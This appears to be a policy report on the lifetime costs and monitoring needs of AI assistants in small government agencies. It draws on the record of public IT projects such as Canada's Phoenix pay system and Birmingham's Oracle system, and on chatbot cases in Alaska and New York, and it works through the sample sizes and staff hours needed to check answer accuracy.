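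AI can help the public without talking to them. When a resident phones about a fence permit, an employee can ask the assistant, which finds the fee schedule in seconds. The employee sees that the new fee doesn't start until 1 July and quotes the current one. During office hours, this gives the town much of the benefit of a chatbot, though staff still have to answer the calls.

When AI flags mistakes in work that people have already done, an error it misses leaves the agency no worse off, provided that staff keep up their usual checks. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) estimates the effect of such flagging on SNAP, the main US food aid programme, using a simulation rather than a trial. If AI flagged 60% of the errors of the kinds it can detect, reviewing only the flagged cases would bring 17 jurisdictions to the target error rate, and adding ordinary review would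 bring the total to 25. If AI flagged all such errors, the figures would be 21 and 27. Ordinary review would still help because it also finds kinds of error that the AI cannot detect.

The policy would rule out public chatbots that compose their own answers, and agents that change records or move money, until the agency could monitor them. A search box that returns links to the town's own pages could stay. The hardest cases are documents such as care assessments, which an employee can check but which may later be used to decide where a child lives. Some councils don't allow AI in these documents at all. An agency that does should at least keep the recording, if the law permits, until a second person has compared it with the written record, because once the recording is deleted nobody can tell an invented sentence from a real one.

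## What the record of government IT projects predicts

All four proposals depend on how an agency will behave years after launch. AI assistants are too new to provide direct evidence of this, but older government IT has a record of more than fifty years. That record is a fair guide if assistants resemble the earlier systems in the ways that affect upkeep.

### Forecasting from a reference class

People usually plan a project by listing the tasks, estimating each one and adding up the estimates, which leaves out the problems they haven't thought of. Daniel Kahneman and Dan Lovallo called the resulting optimism the planning fallacy. *From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (2013) describes a remedy, reference class forecasting. The planner picks a group of similar past projects (the reference class), works out how their results were distributed, and places the new project in that distribution.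 The planner then doesn't have to guess which specific problems will occur.

Suppose a town expects an AI assistant to cost $20,000 in its first year. It finds 50 similar purchases by other towns, and 10 of them cost at least twice their original estimates. If the town wants an 80% chance of staying within its budget, it should set aside about $40,000, however carefully it has planned.

*Reference Class Forecasting for Hong Kong's Major Roadworks Projects* (2017) allows forecasts to be adjusted for differences from past projects, such as the use of AI, but only on strong evidence, because adjustments can bring the original optimism back. Insiders' belief that their project is special is poor evidence. Budzier and Flyvbjerg's *Overspend?* (2012) found that public IT projects that insiders described as unique were three times as likely to go badly over budget.

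*Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* (2013) describes choosing a reference class as both art and science, and notes that the method may miss unprecedented extreme outcomes. There seems to be no collection of results for AI assistants in small agencies, so any forecast has to use older software as its reference class.

### How far IT projects exceed their budgets

The largest study of the question is *The Empirical Reality of IT Project Cost Overruns* (Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues, 2022). It covers 5,392 projects completed between 2002 and 2014, about half of them from US federal agencies, and divides each project's actual cost by its estimate. The median ratio was 1.0, so the typical project cost what its planners expected. The mean was 1.8, because a minority of projects cost many times their estimates.

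About one project in ten cost more than double. Among those, the curve that the researchers fitted puts the chance that a project costs more than x times its estimate at

(x/2)^−1.3.

By this formula, about 41% of the projects that double in cost also exceed four times the estimate, and about 12% exceed ten times. Actual overruns above ten times the estimate were even worse than the formula predicts. A planner who assumed a bell curve would treat such overruns as practically impossible.

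Budzier and Flyvbjerg's earlier study found the same pattern in 1,355 public projects with an average cost of $130 million. The typical project met its budget and finished 24% late, but 18% went more than 25% over budget, and the typical overrun in that group was 130%. If ten projects each carried an independent 18% risk, the chance that at least one would go more than 25% over budget would be 86%. A national government can cover one such overrun, but a town may have only one project and no reserve to cover an overrun on it.

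Flyvbjerg and colleagues split their sample into thirds by size and found similar extremes in each, so small projects are not safer in this respect. The largest overrun relative to budget was on a small workflow customisation budgeted at $1,500 that cost $425,000. In the 2012 study, about a quarter of standard software projects went badly over budget, compared with 18% of custom-built ones. One plausible reason is that buyers often have standard products altered.

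The 2022 paper attributes the extreme cases to faults that spread from one component to others. The researchers simulated a project with 300 components, about half of which had no links, while one had links to 75 others. In each of 5,000 runs, they gave one random component a cost overrun and passed it along the links. The project totals had a similar pattern of rare but extreme overruns, so links between components could produce the pattern, though other causes might too. If the explanation is right, an assistant that only answers from a town's web pages should carry less risk than an agent connected to the permit, payment and address systems.

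The true record is probably somewhat worse than these figures. Only 29 of the 367 firms the researchers approached agreed to share data, and firms with poor results had more reason to refuse. The sample also leaves out cancelled projects. The costs exclude maintenance and operation, which is a more serious limitation for a small agency because the best data on IT projects therefore largely omit the period when its difficulties begin.

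### The CHAOS figures

Discussions of failed IT projects often cite much gloomier figures from the Standish Group, a consultancy. In 1994 it reported that 16% of software projects succeeded, 53% were "challenged" and 31% failed outright (Eveleens, 2009, *The rise and fall of the Chaos report figures*). It put the average cost overrun at 189%.

These figures deserve little weight. The later journal article of the same name, *The Rise and Fall of the Chaos Report Figures*, objects that Standish judged success only by how closely projects matched their estimates of cost, time and functions. A useful system that came in slightly over budget would therefore be rated below a useless one delivered on budget. The measure also penalises overruns but not excessive estimates. An agency that budgeted $100,000 for every $40,000 job would score perfectly on cost, while one whose estimates were equally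 likely to be slightly high or slightly low would exceed its budget half the time. Managers who want a good score therefore have a reason to inflate their budgets.

*How large are software cost overruns?* (Jorgensen and Molokken-Ostvold, 2006) checked Standish's 189% figure against other surveys of cost estimates. *Double Whammy* (2013) summarises further academic objections, including that Standish's sample leaned towards failures and its data collection was opaque. It also cites a survey of 412 project managers that suggested overruns of only about 7%, although managers may be too generous about their own projects.

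Based on the better data, a town should expect an ordinary result and limit the damage from an extreme one. The claim that five in six software projects fail is less useful, because it may lead a town to reject a sensible purchase or assume that nothing it does will matter.

### What governments spend on upkeep

Budgets show what happens after a system is delivered more clearly than project statistics do. The US federal government spends more than $100 billion a year on IT, about 80% of it on operating and maintaining existing systems, according to GAO's *Technology Modernization Fund* (2026). In 2015 the share was about 75%, and the government spent all the money for 5,233 of its roughly 7,000 IT investments on operations and maintenance, according to GAO's *Information Technology* (2016).

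Spending a high share on upkeep isn't proof of waste, because any system that lasts twenty years will cost more to run than to launch. A government with many finished systems should expect to spend most of its money on them. As a rough planning guide, an 80% share means four dollars of upkeep for every dollar of new work, so a town that budgets only for the launch would leave out most of the cost.

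In Britain, upkeep can take 70–85% of the technology budget at large bodies such as NHS England and the Department for Work and Pensions, compared with about 60% at leading digital companies, DSIT reports. Part of the difference comes from old systems, which often cost three to four times as much to maintain as modern alternatives. An estimated 28% of central government systems were legacy systems in 2024, up from 26% a year earlier. These are systems that are out of support, impossible to update or otherwise too risky or costly to keep. About 15% of the organisations that answered DSIT's survey couldn't estimate how much legacy technology they had. The Police National Computer, a database of criminal records, dates from 1974 and was still in use in 2023, according to the National Audit Office's *Digital transformation in government* (2023).

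Agencies often know about these systems but do not replace them. Half the respondents to DSIT's survey said money set aside for fixing legacy systems frequently went to something else. The British driver licensing agency, for example, delayed repairs to a high-risk vehicle system because it needed the money for an urgent change in the law.

Local government has a similar problem with grants. For fourteen years, English councils had to compete for money for digital projects, and the winning bids were always for new initiatives, never maintenance, according to *State of Digital Local Government*, a report by the councils' national association, the LGA. A single bid could cost £20,000–30,000 to prepare. In a later LGA survey, *Local government data capacity and capability*, 71% of the 96 councils that responded said legacy systems were a barrier to using data better. In May 2026, a report from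 the think tank Re:State said government still too often treats digital spending as a one-off programme cost, according to Think Digital Partners' *Public sector reform will stall without legacy IT overhaul* (2026).

A subscription does not solve this, because it has to be paid for every year. DSIT found that less than half of new digital funding in British central government was for day-to-day spending, compared with a public-sector benchmark of 78%. The cost of a subscription can also grow. In 2023, the British public sector's digital spending with managed service providers exceeded the value of the contracts by more than 50%, partly because the scope of the contracts changed. AI projects have the same budgeting problems, and only 16% of those that DSIT describes in central government had a cost forecast.

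### Canada's Phoenix pay system

Canada's Phoenix pay system shows that a project can keep to its budget until launch and become very expensive afterwards. In 2009 the Canadian government set out to replace a 40-year-old system that paid 290,000 employees in 101 departments and agencies. It budgeted C$310 million and expected to save C$70 million a year, according to the Auditor General of Canada's *Building and Implementing the Phoenix Pay System* (2018).

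Much of the saving was to come from cutting staff. The government eliminated about 1,200 posts in 46 departments for pay advisors, the specialists who process pay and correct mistakes. A new pay centre in Miramichi, New Brunswick, replaced them with 550 staff, 460 of them advisors. The move ran from May 2012 to early 2016, and Phoenix went live only in February 2016. So the government lost most of its experienced advisors in those departments before it knew whether the software worked.

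In 2012 IBM, the contractor, estimated that building and launching Phoenix would cost C$274 million, but the approved budget for that work was C$155 million. The executives in charge removed or postponed more than 100 functions, including retroactive pay, and planned less testing rather than ask for more money. In June 2015 they cancelled a trial with one department because the system had major defects and they could not reschedule the trial without delaying the launch. The auditors later examined 111 of the 984 functions that Phoenix needed at launch. Thirty were missing, and a fifth of the rest had failed their tests and never been retested.

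In April 2016, 30% of employees had an error in their pay, and a year later 51% did. By June 2017, Phoenix's overpayments and underpayments totaled over C$520 million. The 2018 audit did not examine the decision to cut the advisors, so it can't show how much of the damage came from losing them and how much from the software. But the two problems probably made each other worse, because the faulty software created more errors to correct and the government had fewer people who knew how to correct them.

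The plan for problems after launch was also weak. The department finished it less than two weeks before Phoenix went live and did not test it. In all but one of its scenarios, Phoenix would keep running while staff fixed the problem. There was also no plan to upgrade the commercial software underlying Phoenix, even though its supplier expected to end support in 2018, two years after launch. The department bought a one-year extension.

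HealthCare.gov recovered in two months, but Phoenix still has problems after ten years. In September 2025 Phoenix had a backlog of 233,653 pay transactions affecting 133,619 employees, and 7% of the transactions were more than six years old, according to the Auditor General of Canada's *Opportunity to address risks before launching the government’s new pay system*. A senior official said in June 2025 that fixing the problems had cost more than C$5 billion, according to GPA's *Auditor General to probe federal pay system modernisation*. That is over 16 times the original budget, and measuring the overrun at launch would have left out nearly all of it.

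The replacement, Dayforce, is expected to cost more than C$4.2 billion, a preliminary estimate that leaves out important costs of moving departments to it. The auditors found that the government was generally managing the new project in a way that could deliver accurate pay. But it had been slow to simplify its pay rules, so the department was already paying an estimated C$4 million or more a year for customisations. The government also shortened the schedule by about three years in January 2026. Global News reports that every department is due to move by March 2031, which leaves limited time to clear the old errors before they carry over.

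### Birmingham's Oracle system

Birmingham City Council, which serves more than a million people in England, replaced its finance and personnel software with an Oracle product in April 2022. The original budget was about £19 million, but the expected cost later passed £100 million. The external auditor, Grant Thornton, strongly criticised how the council had managed the project.

The council had planned to adapt its procedures to the standard software but instead had the software altered to fit them. One altered part, which matched bank transactions with the council's accounts, did not work properly. Staff had to do much of the matching by hand, and the council could not produce reliable accounts. In September 2023 the council in effect declared itself bankrupt, mainly because of equal-pay claims, although the Oracle costs added to its shortfall. It later decided to reinstall the software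 in a form much closer to the standard version.

Organisations find errors in their accounts by matching them with bank records, so Birmingham lost one of its main checks just when a new system made errors more likely. A town would also lose a check if it replaced its website and its assistant in the same month, because the links in its test set would stop working when it most needed to run the test.

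### Smaller projects with better results

Phoenix and Birmingham are famous because they went so badly, and a forecast based only on such cases would repeat the mistake in the CHAOS figures. GAO's 2026 audit of the Technology Modernization Fund gives a less selective picture. The fund pays for federal agencies to improve or replace old systems. By June 2025, it had invested about $1.03 billion in 68 projects. Of the six completed projects that had promised savings, two met their targets or were on track to, and four fell short.

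Some of the smaller projects did reasonably well. The Postal Regulatory Commission, a small federal agency that oversees the US Postal Service, received about $4 million to modernise its IT. It expected no savings but had saved $259,850 by June 2025, when the project was still under way. The Department of Agriculture used $220,000 from the fund to consolidate infrastructure and move to the cloud. It saved $573,119, which was well short of the $943,720 it had expected but more than twice what the fund invested.

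These results concern money and do not show how well the systems work or whether staff will keep them up to date. The agencies also had help that a town would lack, since a board reviewed their proposals and a central office monitored their progress. Still, the results show that a project can miss a target without failing.

Subscription costs removed most of the expected savings from a larger project. The Department of Veterans Affairs had expected to save $210 million by modernising how veterans prove their identity online. In June 2026 it cut the estimate to $35 million because it was keeping identity-check licences that the original estimate had left out.

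### How well the comparison fits an AI assistant

The record of earlier IT projects applies best to AI assistants where the organisation caused the problems. Phoenix had three deputy ministers in the seven years before its launch, and in the fence-permit example nobody was responsible for retesting the assistant. Grants that pay for a launch but not for upkeep will affect a chatbot just as they affected earlier systems, and so will unclear requirements. Canada is about to automate pay rules that it has not simplified. If a town's fee schedule leaves unclear who owes the business fee, any model will give unreliable answers about it.

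The record is a weaker guide to cost. Most of the systems in it took years to build, and Budzier and Flyvbjerg found that each extra year added 4.2 percentage points to the average cost risk. A town can start a subscription within weeks, try it on a few questions and cancel at the end of the term. Governments have stopped AI projects before, as New York City did with its chatbot and the British government did with several pilots. So there is a reasonable case for a lower cost forecast if the town uses the product as sold and connects it to nothing else. That case weakens with each alteration or link to another system.

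The record of older government systems may make AI systems look easier to maintain than they are. The Police National Computer has outlived many attempts to modernise government, partly because old software keeps doing the same thing if left alone. Neglect made such systems costly and insecure, but it did not usually change their answers. An AI assistant's answers can change even if the agency does nothing. Canada could buy another year of support for its Phoenix pay system, but a town has no similar way to keep a retired model running. An assistant's errors are also harder to notice than incorrect pay.

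This record suggests that an ordinary assistant is unlikely to ruin a small agency financially. The more likely failure is that the assistant keeps answering after the grant has ended and the employee who chose it has left. To prevent this, a town could include three years of fees and staff time in the first budget, name the person who will check the assistant, and set a date to shut it down unless the council votes to renew it.

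An agency's ability to stop using a system also depends on whether it has kept the staff and processes the system replaced. Canada could not simply return to its old arrangements in 2016 because it had eliminated the jobs of the people who ran them. If a town cuts its counter hours in the month its chatbot launches, it loses much of the benefit of being able to cancel the subscription. It would be safer to keep the counter staff until the chatbot has been through at least one model change and one change of fees.

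## How much monitoring an assistant needs

A town that keeps its counter staff until its chatbot has been through a model change still needs a way to tell whether the change made the answers worse. Monitoring is any measurement of an assistant after launch, by tests, logs, samples of answers or feedback from users. Managed services, in-house teams and shared services all depend on it, and the case for limiting assistants to work that staff can check rests on the assumption that small agencies cannot do enough monitoring. The choice among these approaches therefore depends largely on how many hours monitoring takes and how much of it someone else can do.

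### Six kinds of monitoring

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's standards agency, surveyed the field in a publication numbered AI 800-4. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, drew on 87 papers and on three workshops in 2025 with more than 200 people from federal agencies, companies, universities and other organisations. They sorted monitoring into six kinds but left open who should do each. For a small agency that buys a managed service, the work would probably divide like this:

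| Kind | What it measures | Small agency | Vendor | Shared service |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Whether the assistant still works as intended | Yes, against its own fees and rules | Yes, for faults in the model or retrieval | Yes, for questions common to all members |
| Operational | Whether the service is running and fast enough | Can notice an outage | Yes | Yes, if it hosts the assistant |
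| Human factors | How people use the assistant and whether its answers are clear to them | Yes, through complaints and counter staff | Partly, through usage data | Yes, through user research |
| Security | Whether attackers can misuse it | Only which staff have access | Yes | Yes, by hiring testers |
| Compliance | Whether it follows laws and policies | Yes, for its own legal duties | Partly | Partly, through shared legal advice |
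| Large-scale impacts | Its wider effects on people | Hardly | Hardly | Partly, by comparing many agencies |

A small agency can contribute most to monitoring functionality, because a vendor can see that an answer has changed but may not know which fence fee is right. The vendor is better placed to monitor security, because it sees attacks across many customers. The Government Digital Service reported that during two public pilots of GOV.UK Chat, people asked about 26,000 questions and made 508 attempts to trick the assistant into an inappropriate answer, all of which failed. At that rate, a town with 200 questions a month would see about four attempts a month, too few to show whether its defences work, while a vendor with 200 such customers would see about 800.

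### What the NIST workshops found missing

A town cannot buy a standard monitoring package, because nobody has agreed what it should contain. Workshop participants told NIST that they had no standards to monitor against, and one said, "It's often unclear what exactly to monitor and how." Some asked whether anyone had assessed the commercial monitoring tools. Others did not know what to do when a tool detected something unusual. Monitoring is difficult partly because each use needs its own measures, so a test for a permit chatbot does not help with a tool that summarises meetings.

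Participants also said they lacked reliable sets of correct answers for checking an assistant's output. A small agency may have less trouble with this than a large company running a general-purpose assistant, because most of what that company's users ask has no official answer. A town can check its assistant's answers against a fee schedule and an ordinance book, or ask a clerk who knows both.

Several participants said that thorough monitoring was expensive, particularly when people had to review the output, and that organisations might avoid it for that reason. They also found it hard to hire qualified staff or train existing ones. One warned that an organisation without enough AI experts could end up with "blind spots and overconfidence", because it would not know what it had failed to measure. Another said that vendors add AI features faster than a customer can check them.

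These are opinions rather than measurements, and Rao and colleagues give no dollar figures. The participants were mostly academics, companies, outside evaluators and federal officials. If they find monitoring costly and confusing, a town clerk is unlikely to find it easier, although the clerk has a much narrower system to monitor.

### Alaska's probate assistant

Alaska's state courts provide one of the best-documented examples of how much work it takes to check an AI assistant's answers. The courts wanted an assistant for probate, the court process for passing on a dead person's property. They intended it as a cheap counterpart to their family law helpline, where employees explain forms and procedures. LawDroid, a legal technology company, built the Alaska Virtual Assistant (AVA) with a grant from the National Center for State Courts, a nonprofit that advises state courts. AVA answers only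 from the court system's own web pages.

NBC News' *Alaska's court system built an AI chatbot. It didn’t go smoothly* (2026) reports that the chatbot, AVA, was supposed to take three months but had taken well over 15 by January 2026. Early versions invented information even though the team had instructed them to use only the court's documents. When someone asked where to get legal help, AVA suggested the alumni network of an Alaska law school, but the state has no law school. The team also removed AVA's condolences after test users complained that they had already heard enough of them.

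The team wrote 91 questions to measure AVA's accuracy, such as which form a person needs to transfer the title of a dead relative's car. According to Court Leader's Advantage (2026), a podcast for court managers, team members put each question to AVA, recorded the answer and judged its accuracy and clarity, and LawDroid then adjusted the system. They repeated this process several times. Jeannie Sato, the court system's director of access to justice services, told NBC News that the full list took too long to run and review, so the team cut it to 16 questions (the podcast's page gives 15). These included questions AVA had previously got wrong, complicated questions, and basic questions that the team expected people to ask often.

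Computing cost little. LawDroid's founder, Tom Martin, said that in one setup 20 queries cost about 11 cents. At that price, all 91 questions would cost about 50 cents. But the court lacked time from people who knew enough about probate to judge the answers. In *Chatbots for justice*, Runyon (2025) draws on AVA and a similar Canadian project to suggest that courts set aside at least 30% of one employee's time to build and review the content and evaluate the answers, and 30% of another's for technical development. Together that is about 24 hours a week, which covers building the assistant as well as checking it.

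The court's administrative director, Stacey Marz, wanted AVA to be "100% accurate", since a wrong answer could seriously harm a family or an estate. No test can establish that. AVA would have to answer about 3,000 random questions without an error just to show, with reasonable confidence, that fewer than one answer in 1,000 is wrong. *When courts meet GenAI* (Butler, 2026) reports that Marz said the team no longer expected AVA to match the help that its human facilitators give, and that the court kept its warnings to users even after careful testing.

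AVA went live in January 2026. Martin expects to check it regularly, and perhaps update its instructions or model, as providers release new versions and retire old ones. The court system still offers AVA on its self-help pages but seems to have published no figures on how many people use it or how often its answers are right. The Alaska Court System's *Alaska Virtual Assistant (AVA) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* says the court keeps a transcript of questions and answers, may review them, and may ask outside organisations to audit their quality and publish a report. Such an audit would show much more than the 16 questions can, because it would cover what people actually ask.

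Beagle+, a similar assistant in British Columbia, has had far more checking. The nonprofit People's Law School launched it in 2024 to answer everyday legal questions. Legal experts have reviewed more than 5,300 of its conversations, helped by a dashboard that flags possible errors, according to Cyberjustice Laboratory's *AI as a Gateway to Justice*. At three minutes per conversation, that would take about 265 hours. The project says accuracy rose from 70% with an early model to 90% with a newer one, and to 99% after further work on retrieval, filtering and legal review. The 99% figure is self-reported, but it suggests that a small organisation can reach high accuracy on a defined subject if experts keep reading the answers.

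### New York's MyCity chatbot

New York City had far more resources than a small agency, including a technology office and a budget of more than $100 million for the wider MyCity website. It also had weekly reports on its chatbot's performance, but they gave a misleading picture.

New York City launched its chatbot in September 2023 to answer business owners' questions and expanded it to cover general city services in March 2025. In 2024 reporters found that it gave illegal advice, for example that employers could take a cut of their workers' tips. The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active Despite Widespread Evidence* (2024) reported in April of that year that the chatbot was still online. The city later added disclaimers and improved some of the answers.

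The New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation* (2025) examined the office's claim that the city's chatbot was consistently more than 95% accurate. The auditors found that the office had divided the number of accurate answers by the number of prompts "recorded" rather than the number of questions people asked. When they divided by questions asked, accuracy in August 2025 ranged from 84.8% to 92.7%. They did not regrade the answers, so the whole difference came from the choice of denominator. The office's rate also left out answers it had marked as having "Room for Improvement".

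Both sides can be right about the arithmetic. Suppose people ask a chatbot 1,000 questions, it answers 900 of them, and 864 of the answers are accurate. Its answers are accurate 96% of the time, but it helps with only 86% of the questions. An agency should ask its vendor for both figures, because it needs the first to judge the risk of misleading someone and the second to judge whether the service is worth having. For GOV.UK Chat, the Government Digital Service reports 90% accuracy and an answer rate of 88% for questions within its scope. If the accuracy figure covers only questions that got an answer, about 79% of those in-scope questions received an accurate one.

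User ratings caused a similar dispute. People asked more than 2,200 questions in July and August 2025 and left 70 thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings, 50 of them negative. The auditors put dissatisfaction at 71% of those who gave feedback, while the technology office said negative feedback was around 2.25% of all responses. Both figures probably describe much the same ratings, since 50 is 2.3% of 2,200. The office's figure counts everyone who gave no rating as satisfied, while the auditors' figure covers only people who gave one, and a NIST participant had warned that surveys of this kind attract mainly the unhappy. With no information about the other 97%, the true share of dissatisfied users could be anything from 2% to 99%. Ratings are useful for finding particular bad answers, but they are a poor measure of how common those answers are.

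The auditors also tested the chatbot. They asked whether a restaurant could put its trash five feet from its property line, and the chatbot said it had no information on that. When they asked again in the same words, it gave a detailed answer. It failed on a question about summer camps for a "kid 5 year old" but succeeded when the wording was "5 year old kid", and even writing "nyc" instead of "NYC" could change the response. The auditors noted that this sensitivity to wording could particularly affect people with learning disabilities or limited English. The office had reported no inconsistent answers for August.

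A test that asks each question once will often miss a fault that appears only some of the time. If an assistant fails on a question one time in five, a single attempt has a 20% chance of revealing the fault, and three attempts have a 49% chance. A clerk should therefore repeat the most important questions and phrase some of them the way residents do.

The city originally planned to build MyCity with its own staff, but it had too few employees and ended up using about 50 vendors under more than 120 agreements. The auditors blamed poor project management and contract oversight for the wider website's failings. The technology office rejected that finding and all seven of the audit's recommendations, but it agreed that a larger in-house team would help it build knowledge and rely less on consultants.

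In its reply, attached to the audit (New York City Comptroller, 2025), the office argued that the auditors lacked the technical expertise to assess the program. The office said that the chatbot was 95–99% accurate and that staff already ran structured tests for weaknesses. Its evidence of those tests was a one-page summary from 2023. The auditors' sample was small, and they acknowledged that their results could not be projected to all of the chatbot's answers. But two different answers to the same question are enough to show that the August report missed something.

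In January 2026 the new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, called the chatbot "functionally unusable" and said it was costing about half a million dollars. The city had taken it down by 4 February, according to The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026). The mayor's spokesperson said that a member of his transition team had seen the press reports and suggested closing the chatbot to save money. The closure came almost two years after reporters had exposed the chatbot's errors, and it resulted from a budget gap and a change of mayor, not from any limit the city had set on acceptable accuracy.

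New York has since budgeted $1.4 million for six employees at an Office of Algorithmic Accountability, which a city law required by June 2026. City & State's *Mamdani's government has started to embrace AI. Will he?* (2026) reports that there was still no sign of the office in July. A small agency has no comptroller's audit team or newsroom testing its chatbot, so it is more likely than New York to believe a figure that makes the chatbot look better than it is.

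### How many answers to test

Much of the cost of monitoring an assistant comes from having someone read its answers. How many they need to read depends on what the agency wants to learn.

The rule in *Counting the Bandages* for when an agency could skip review also works in reverse. After n randomly chosen questions without a mistake, the highest error rate that remains reasonably plausible, known as the 95% upper bound, is:

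q = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

The bound is about 17% for 16 questions and about 3% for 91. An assistant that answered all 16 correctly could therefore still give a wrong answer about one time in six.

These figures show only roughly how much Alaska gave up by shortening its list, because the formula assumes random questions and the court picked its questions by hand. A clean result on hard questions is stronger evidence than the formula implies. But LawDroid adjusted AVA in response to the test, and a system tends to do better on questions it was tuned on than on new ones. An agency can guard against this by withholding some of its questions from the vendor.

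It takes many more answers to detect a change in accuracy than to find a serious fault. Suppose a town wants to know whether a new model version has lowered accuracy from p₁ to p₂. It accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm and wants an 80% chance of noticing a real fall. The usual approximation for the number of independent answers it has to grade from each version is

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)².

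For a fall from 95% to 90%, this gives 7.85 × (0.0475 + 0.09) / 0.0025, or roughly 430. The table shows the results as staff time, assuming a reader needs three minutes to check an answer against its source.

| Accuracy falls from 95% to | Answers to grade per version | Hours to grade both versions |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 430 | 43 |
| 85% | 140 | 14 |
| 75% | 46 | 5 |

A clerk can detect a collapse in accuracy in an afternoon, but detecting a fall of five percentage points, which would double the number of wrong answers, takes more than a working week. Checking an answer to a legal question probably takes longer than the three minutes assumed here. At ten minutes per answer, detecting the five-point fall (first row) would take 143 hours.

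The town can reduce the work by asking both versions the same questions. Most answers will be right both times, and only the questions on which the versions differ provide evidence of a change. If 7% of answers change from right to wrong and 2% change from wrong to right, accuracy again falls by five points, but about 280 questions are enough to detect it. If the town graded the old version's answers when it launched the assistant, it only has to grade the new ones.

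A small agency may not have enough real questions to sample. An assistant that answers 40 questions a week needs almost 11 weeks to collect 430, and the new version is in use all that time. Fifty towns on the same product could collect them in days. If each town spent about half an hour grading nine answers, they would have 450. The combined result would show whether the new model was worse in general, though it could easily hide a fault that affected only one town.

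For local faults, a targeted check works much better than a random sample. If 2% of residents' questions are about fence permits, a random sample of 20 conversations has about a two-in-three chance of including none of them. A clerk who asks the assistant about fence permits on the day the fee changes can find the error in a few minutes. Random samples are useful for finding problems that nobody has thought to look for.

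### Grading answers with a second model

A second language model can grade hundreds of answers in minutes, using the question and the correct answer or source page to check each one. NIST's participants asked how to combine this method with human review, and Rao and colleagues list the right balance between the two among the field's unsettled questions. The Government Digital Service uses both subject experts and automated tools. In its first public pilot, the team also scored 1,084 question-and-answer pairs by hand.

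The AI checkers in the 2026 experiment by Fox and colleagues often missed omissions in medical notes, which is the best reason for caution. Many of GOV.UK Chat's failures are also omissions, so an automated grader could miss them unless it works from a list of the points a complete answer must contain.

A grader may also share the assistant's mistakes. Cyberjustice Laboratory reports that Beagle+ at first supported the common but false belief that private car sales in British Columbia are always final. A second model trained on similar text might well have marked that answer correct. Giving the grader the correct rule reduces this risk, but a person still has to write the rule.

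Even so, an imperfect grader can save a lot of reading. Suppose it flags 80% of wrong answers and also, by mistake, 10% of right ones. Of 1,000 answers, 50 are wrong. The grader flags 40 of these and 95 good answers, so a person reads 135 answers instead of 1,000 and finds 40 of the 50 errors. The raw share of flags, 13.5%, greatly overstates the true error rate of 5%. The agency can correct it with

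true error rate = (share flagged − false alarm rate) / (detection rate − false alarm rate),

which here is (0.135 − 0.10) / (0.80 − 0.10), or 5%. This works only if someone has measured the grader's own two rates on answers that people have graded, including enough wrong ones.

By the same calculation as before, detecting a fall in accuracy from 95% to 90% with such a grader takes about 1,650 answers per version instead of 430, because the share of answers flagged rises only from 13.5% to 17%. At AVA's price of 11 cents for 20 queries, those answers would cost about $9, plus a similar amount for grading. The difficulty is finding 1,650 different questions. A model can rephrase 100 questions many times, which is a good test for the inconsistencies New York had, but 16 versions of the fence question are not 16 independent pieces of evidence about accuracy.

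The model that grades the assistant's answers can also drift. If the agency or its vendor changes both models in the same month, nobody can tell whether the assistant got worse or the grader got stricter. Changing one at a time is safer, as is regrading a batch of old answers whenever the grader changes.

Some checks don't need a second model. An ordinary program can send the assistant a question about the fence fee every night and trigger an alert if the reply doesn't contain "$90". The program would wrongly pass an answer that gave both $90 and $75 without saying which applies, and it can't evaluate an explanation. But it is predictable and cheap to run, and it works well for the fees, dates, phone numbers and web links that appear throughout a small agency's documents.

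None of this evidence comes from testing automated grading on residents' questions to a town. For now, a small agency can reasonably use an automated grader to choose which answers a person reads first. It has much less reason to accept a vendor's accuracy figure based on automated grading alone. It should ask the vendor how often people checked the grader and what they found.

### A schedule that depends on the stakes

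NIST's participants could not agree on how often to monitor, or on whether to do it on a fixed schedule or in response to events. An assistant needs both scheduled checks and checks after events, because the agency knows when some changes happen but not others. The table gives a possible schedule for two public assistants, one that answers questions about fees, opening hours and trash collection, and one that covers appeal deadlines, benefits or court procedure. The hours are based on three minutes per answer for the first assistant and five for the second, somewhat longer for each check after a document change, and 60 document changes and two new model versions a year.

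| Check | Low stakes: hours a year | High stakes: hours a year |
|---|---|---|
| Ask the affected questions after each document change | 5 | 10 |
| Rerun the test set | 30 (50 questions a month) | 130 (30 questions a week) |
| Read a random sample of real conversations | 12 (20 a month) | 87 (20 a week) |
| Grade answers from each new model version | 14 (140 answers each time) | 72 (430 answers each time) |
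| Keep the test set up to date | 12 | 24 |
| **Total** | **73** | **323** |

Monitoring the low-stakes assistant takes about an hour and a half a week. A clerk could probably find that time, though not always in the week it is needed. Monitoring the high-stakes one takes just over six hours a week, or about 16% of a full-time job, which is a lot for a town whose clerk also runs payroll. These figures cover only the agency's share of the monitoring, since the vendor still has to watch for outages and attacks. They also leave out the first round of grading before launch and the time needed to fix any problems the checks find.

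Small samples of conversations reliably catch only common problems. If a fault affects 10% of conversations, a sample of 20 has an 88% chance of including at least one case. If it affects 2%, the chance is 33%. Weekly samples would probably catch the rarer fault within a month, but with monthly samples it could easily go unnoticed for a quarter. Reviewers also need access to the conversation logs, which the agency has to secure in its contract. They should read every negatively rated conversation as well, but count those separately so they don't distort the sample.

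An assistant that helps staff draft documents and take notes needs less monitoring, provided that an employee actually checks each output before use. An agency could compare ten finished documents with their sources every three months, at 15 minutes each, and try 20 familiar tasks after a model change. This would take roughly 15 hours a year and show whether reviewers are missing errors, which most of the British councils with AI note-takers do not know.

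Agents that book inspections or issue refunds need the most monitoring. In addition to the high-stakes schedule, someone should compare the agent's list of actions with the permit or payment records every working day, and trace 20 transactions a week from the resident's request to the final entry. If the daily comparison and each trace take ten minutes, these checks add about 215 hours a year and bring the total to around 540, a quarter of a full-time job. Few small agencies could spare that much staff time, and the work requires someone who understands both systems.

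A shared service can take over much of the work by testing new model versions and rerunning the common questions for all its members. An agency with a high-stakes assistant would still have to check its own document changes, read its conversations and maintain its answers, but its total workload would fall from 323 hours a year to about 120. A vendor could run the same tests, but the agency would then depend on the vendor to report its own failures.

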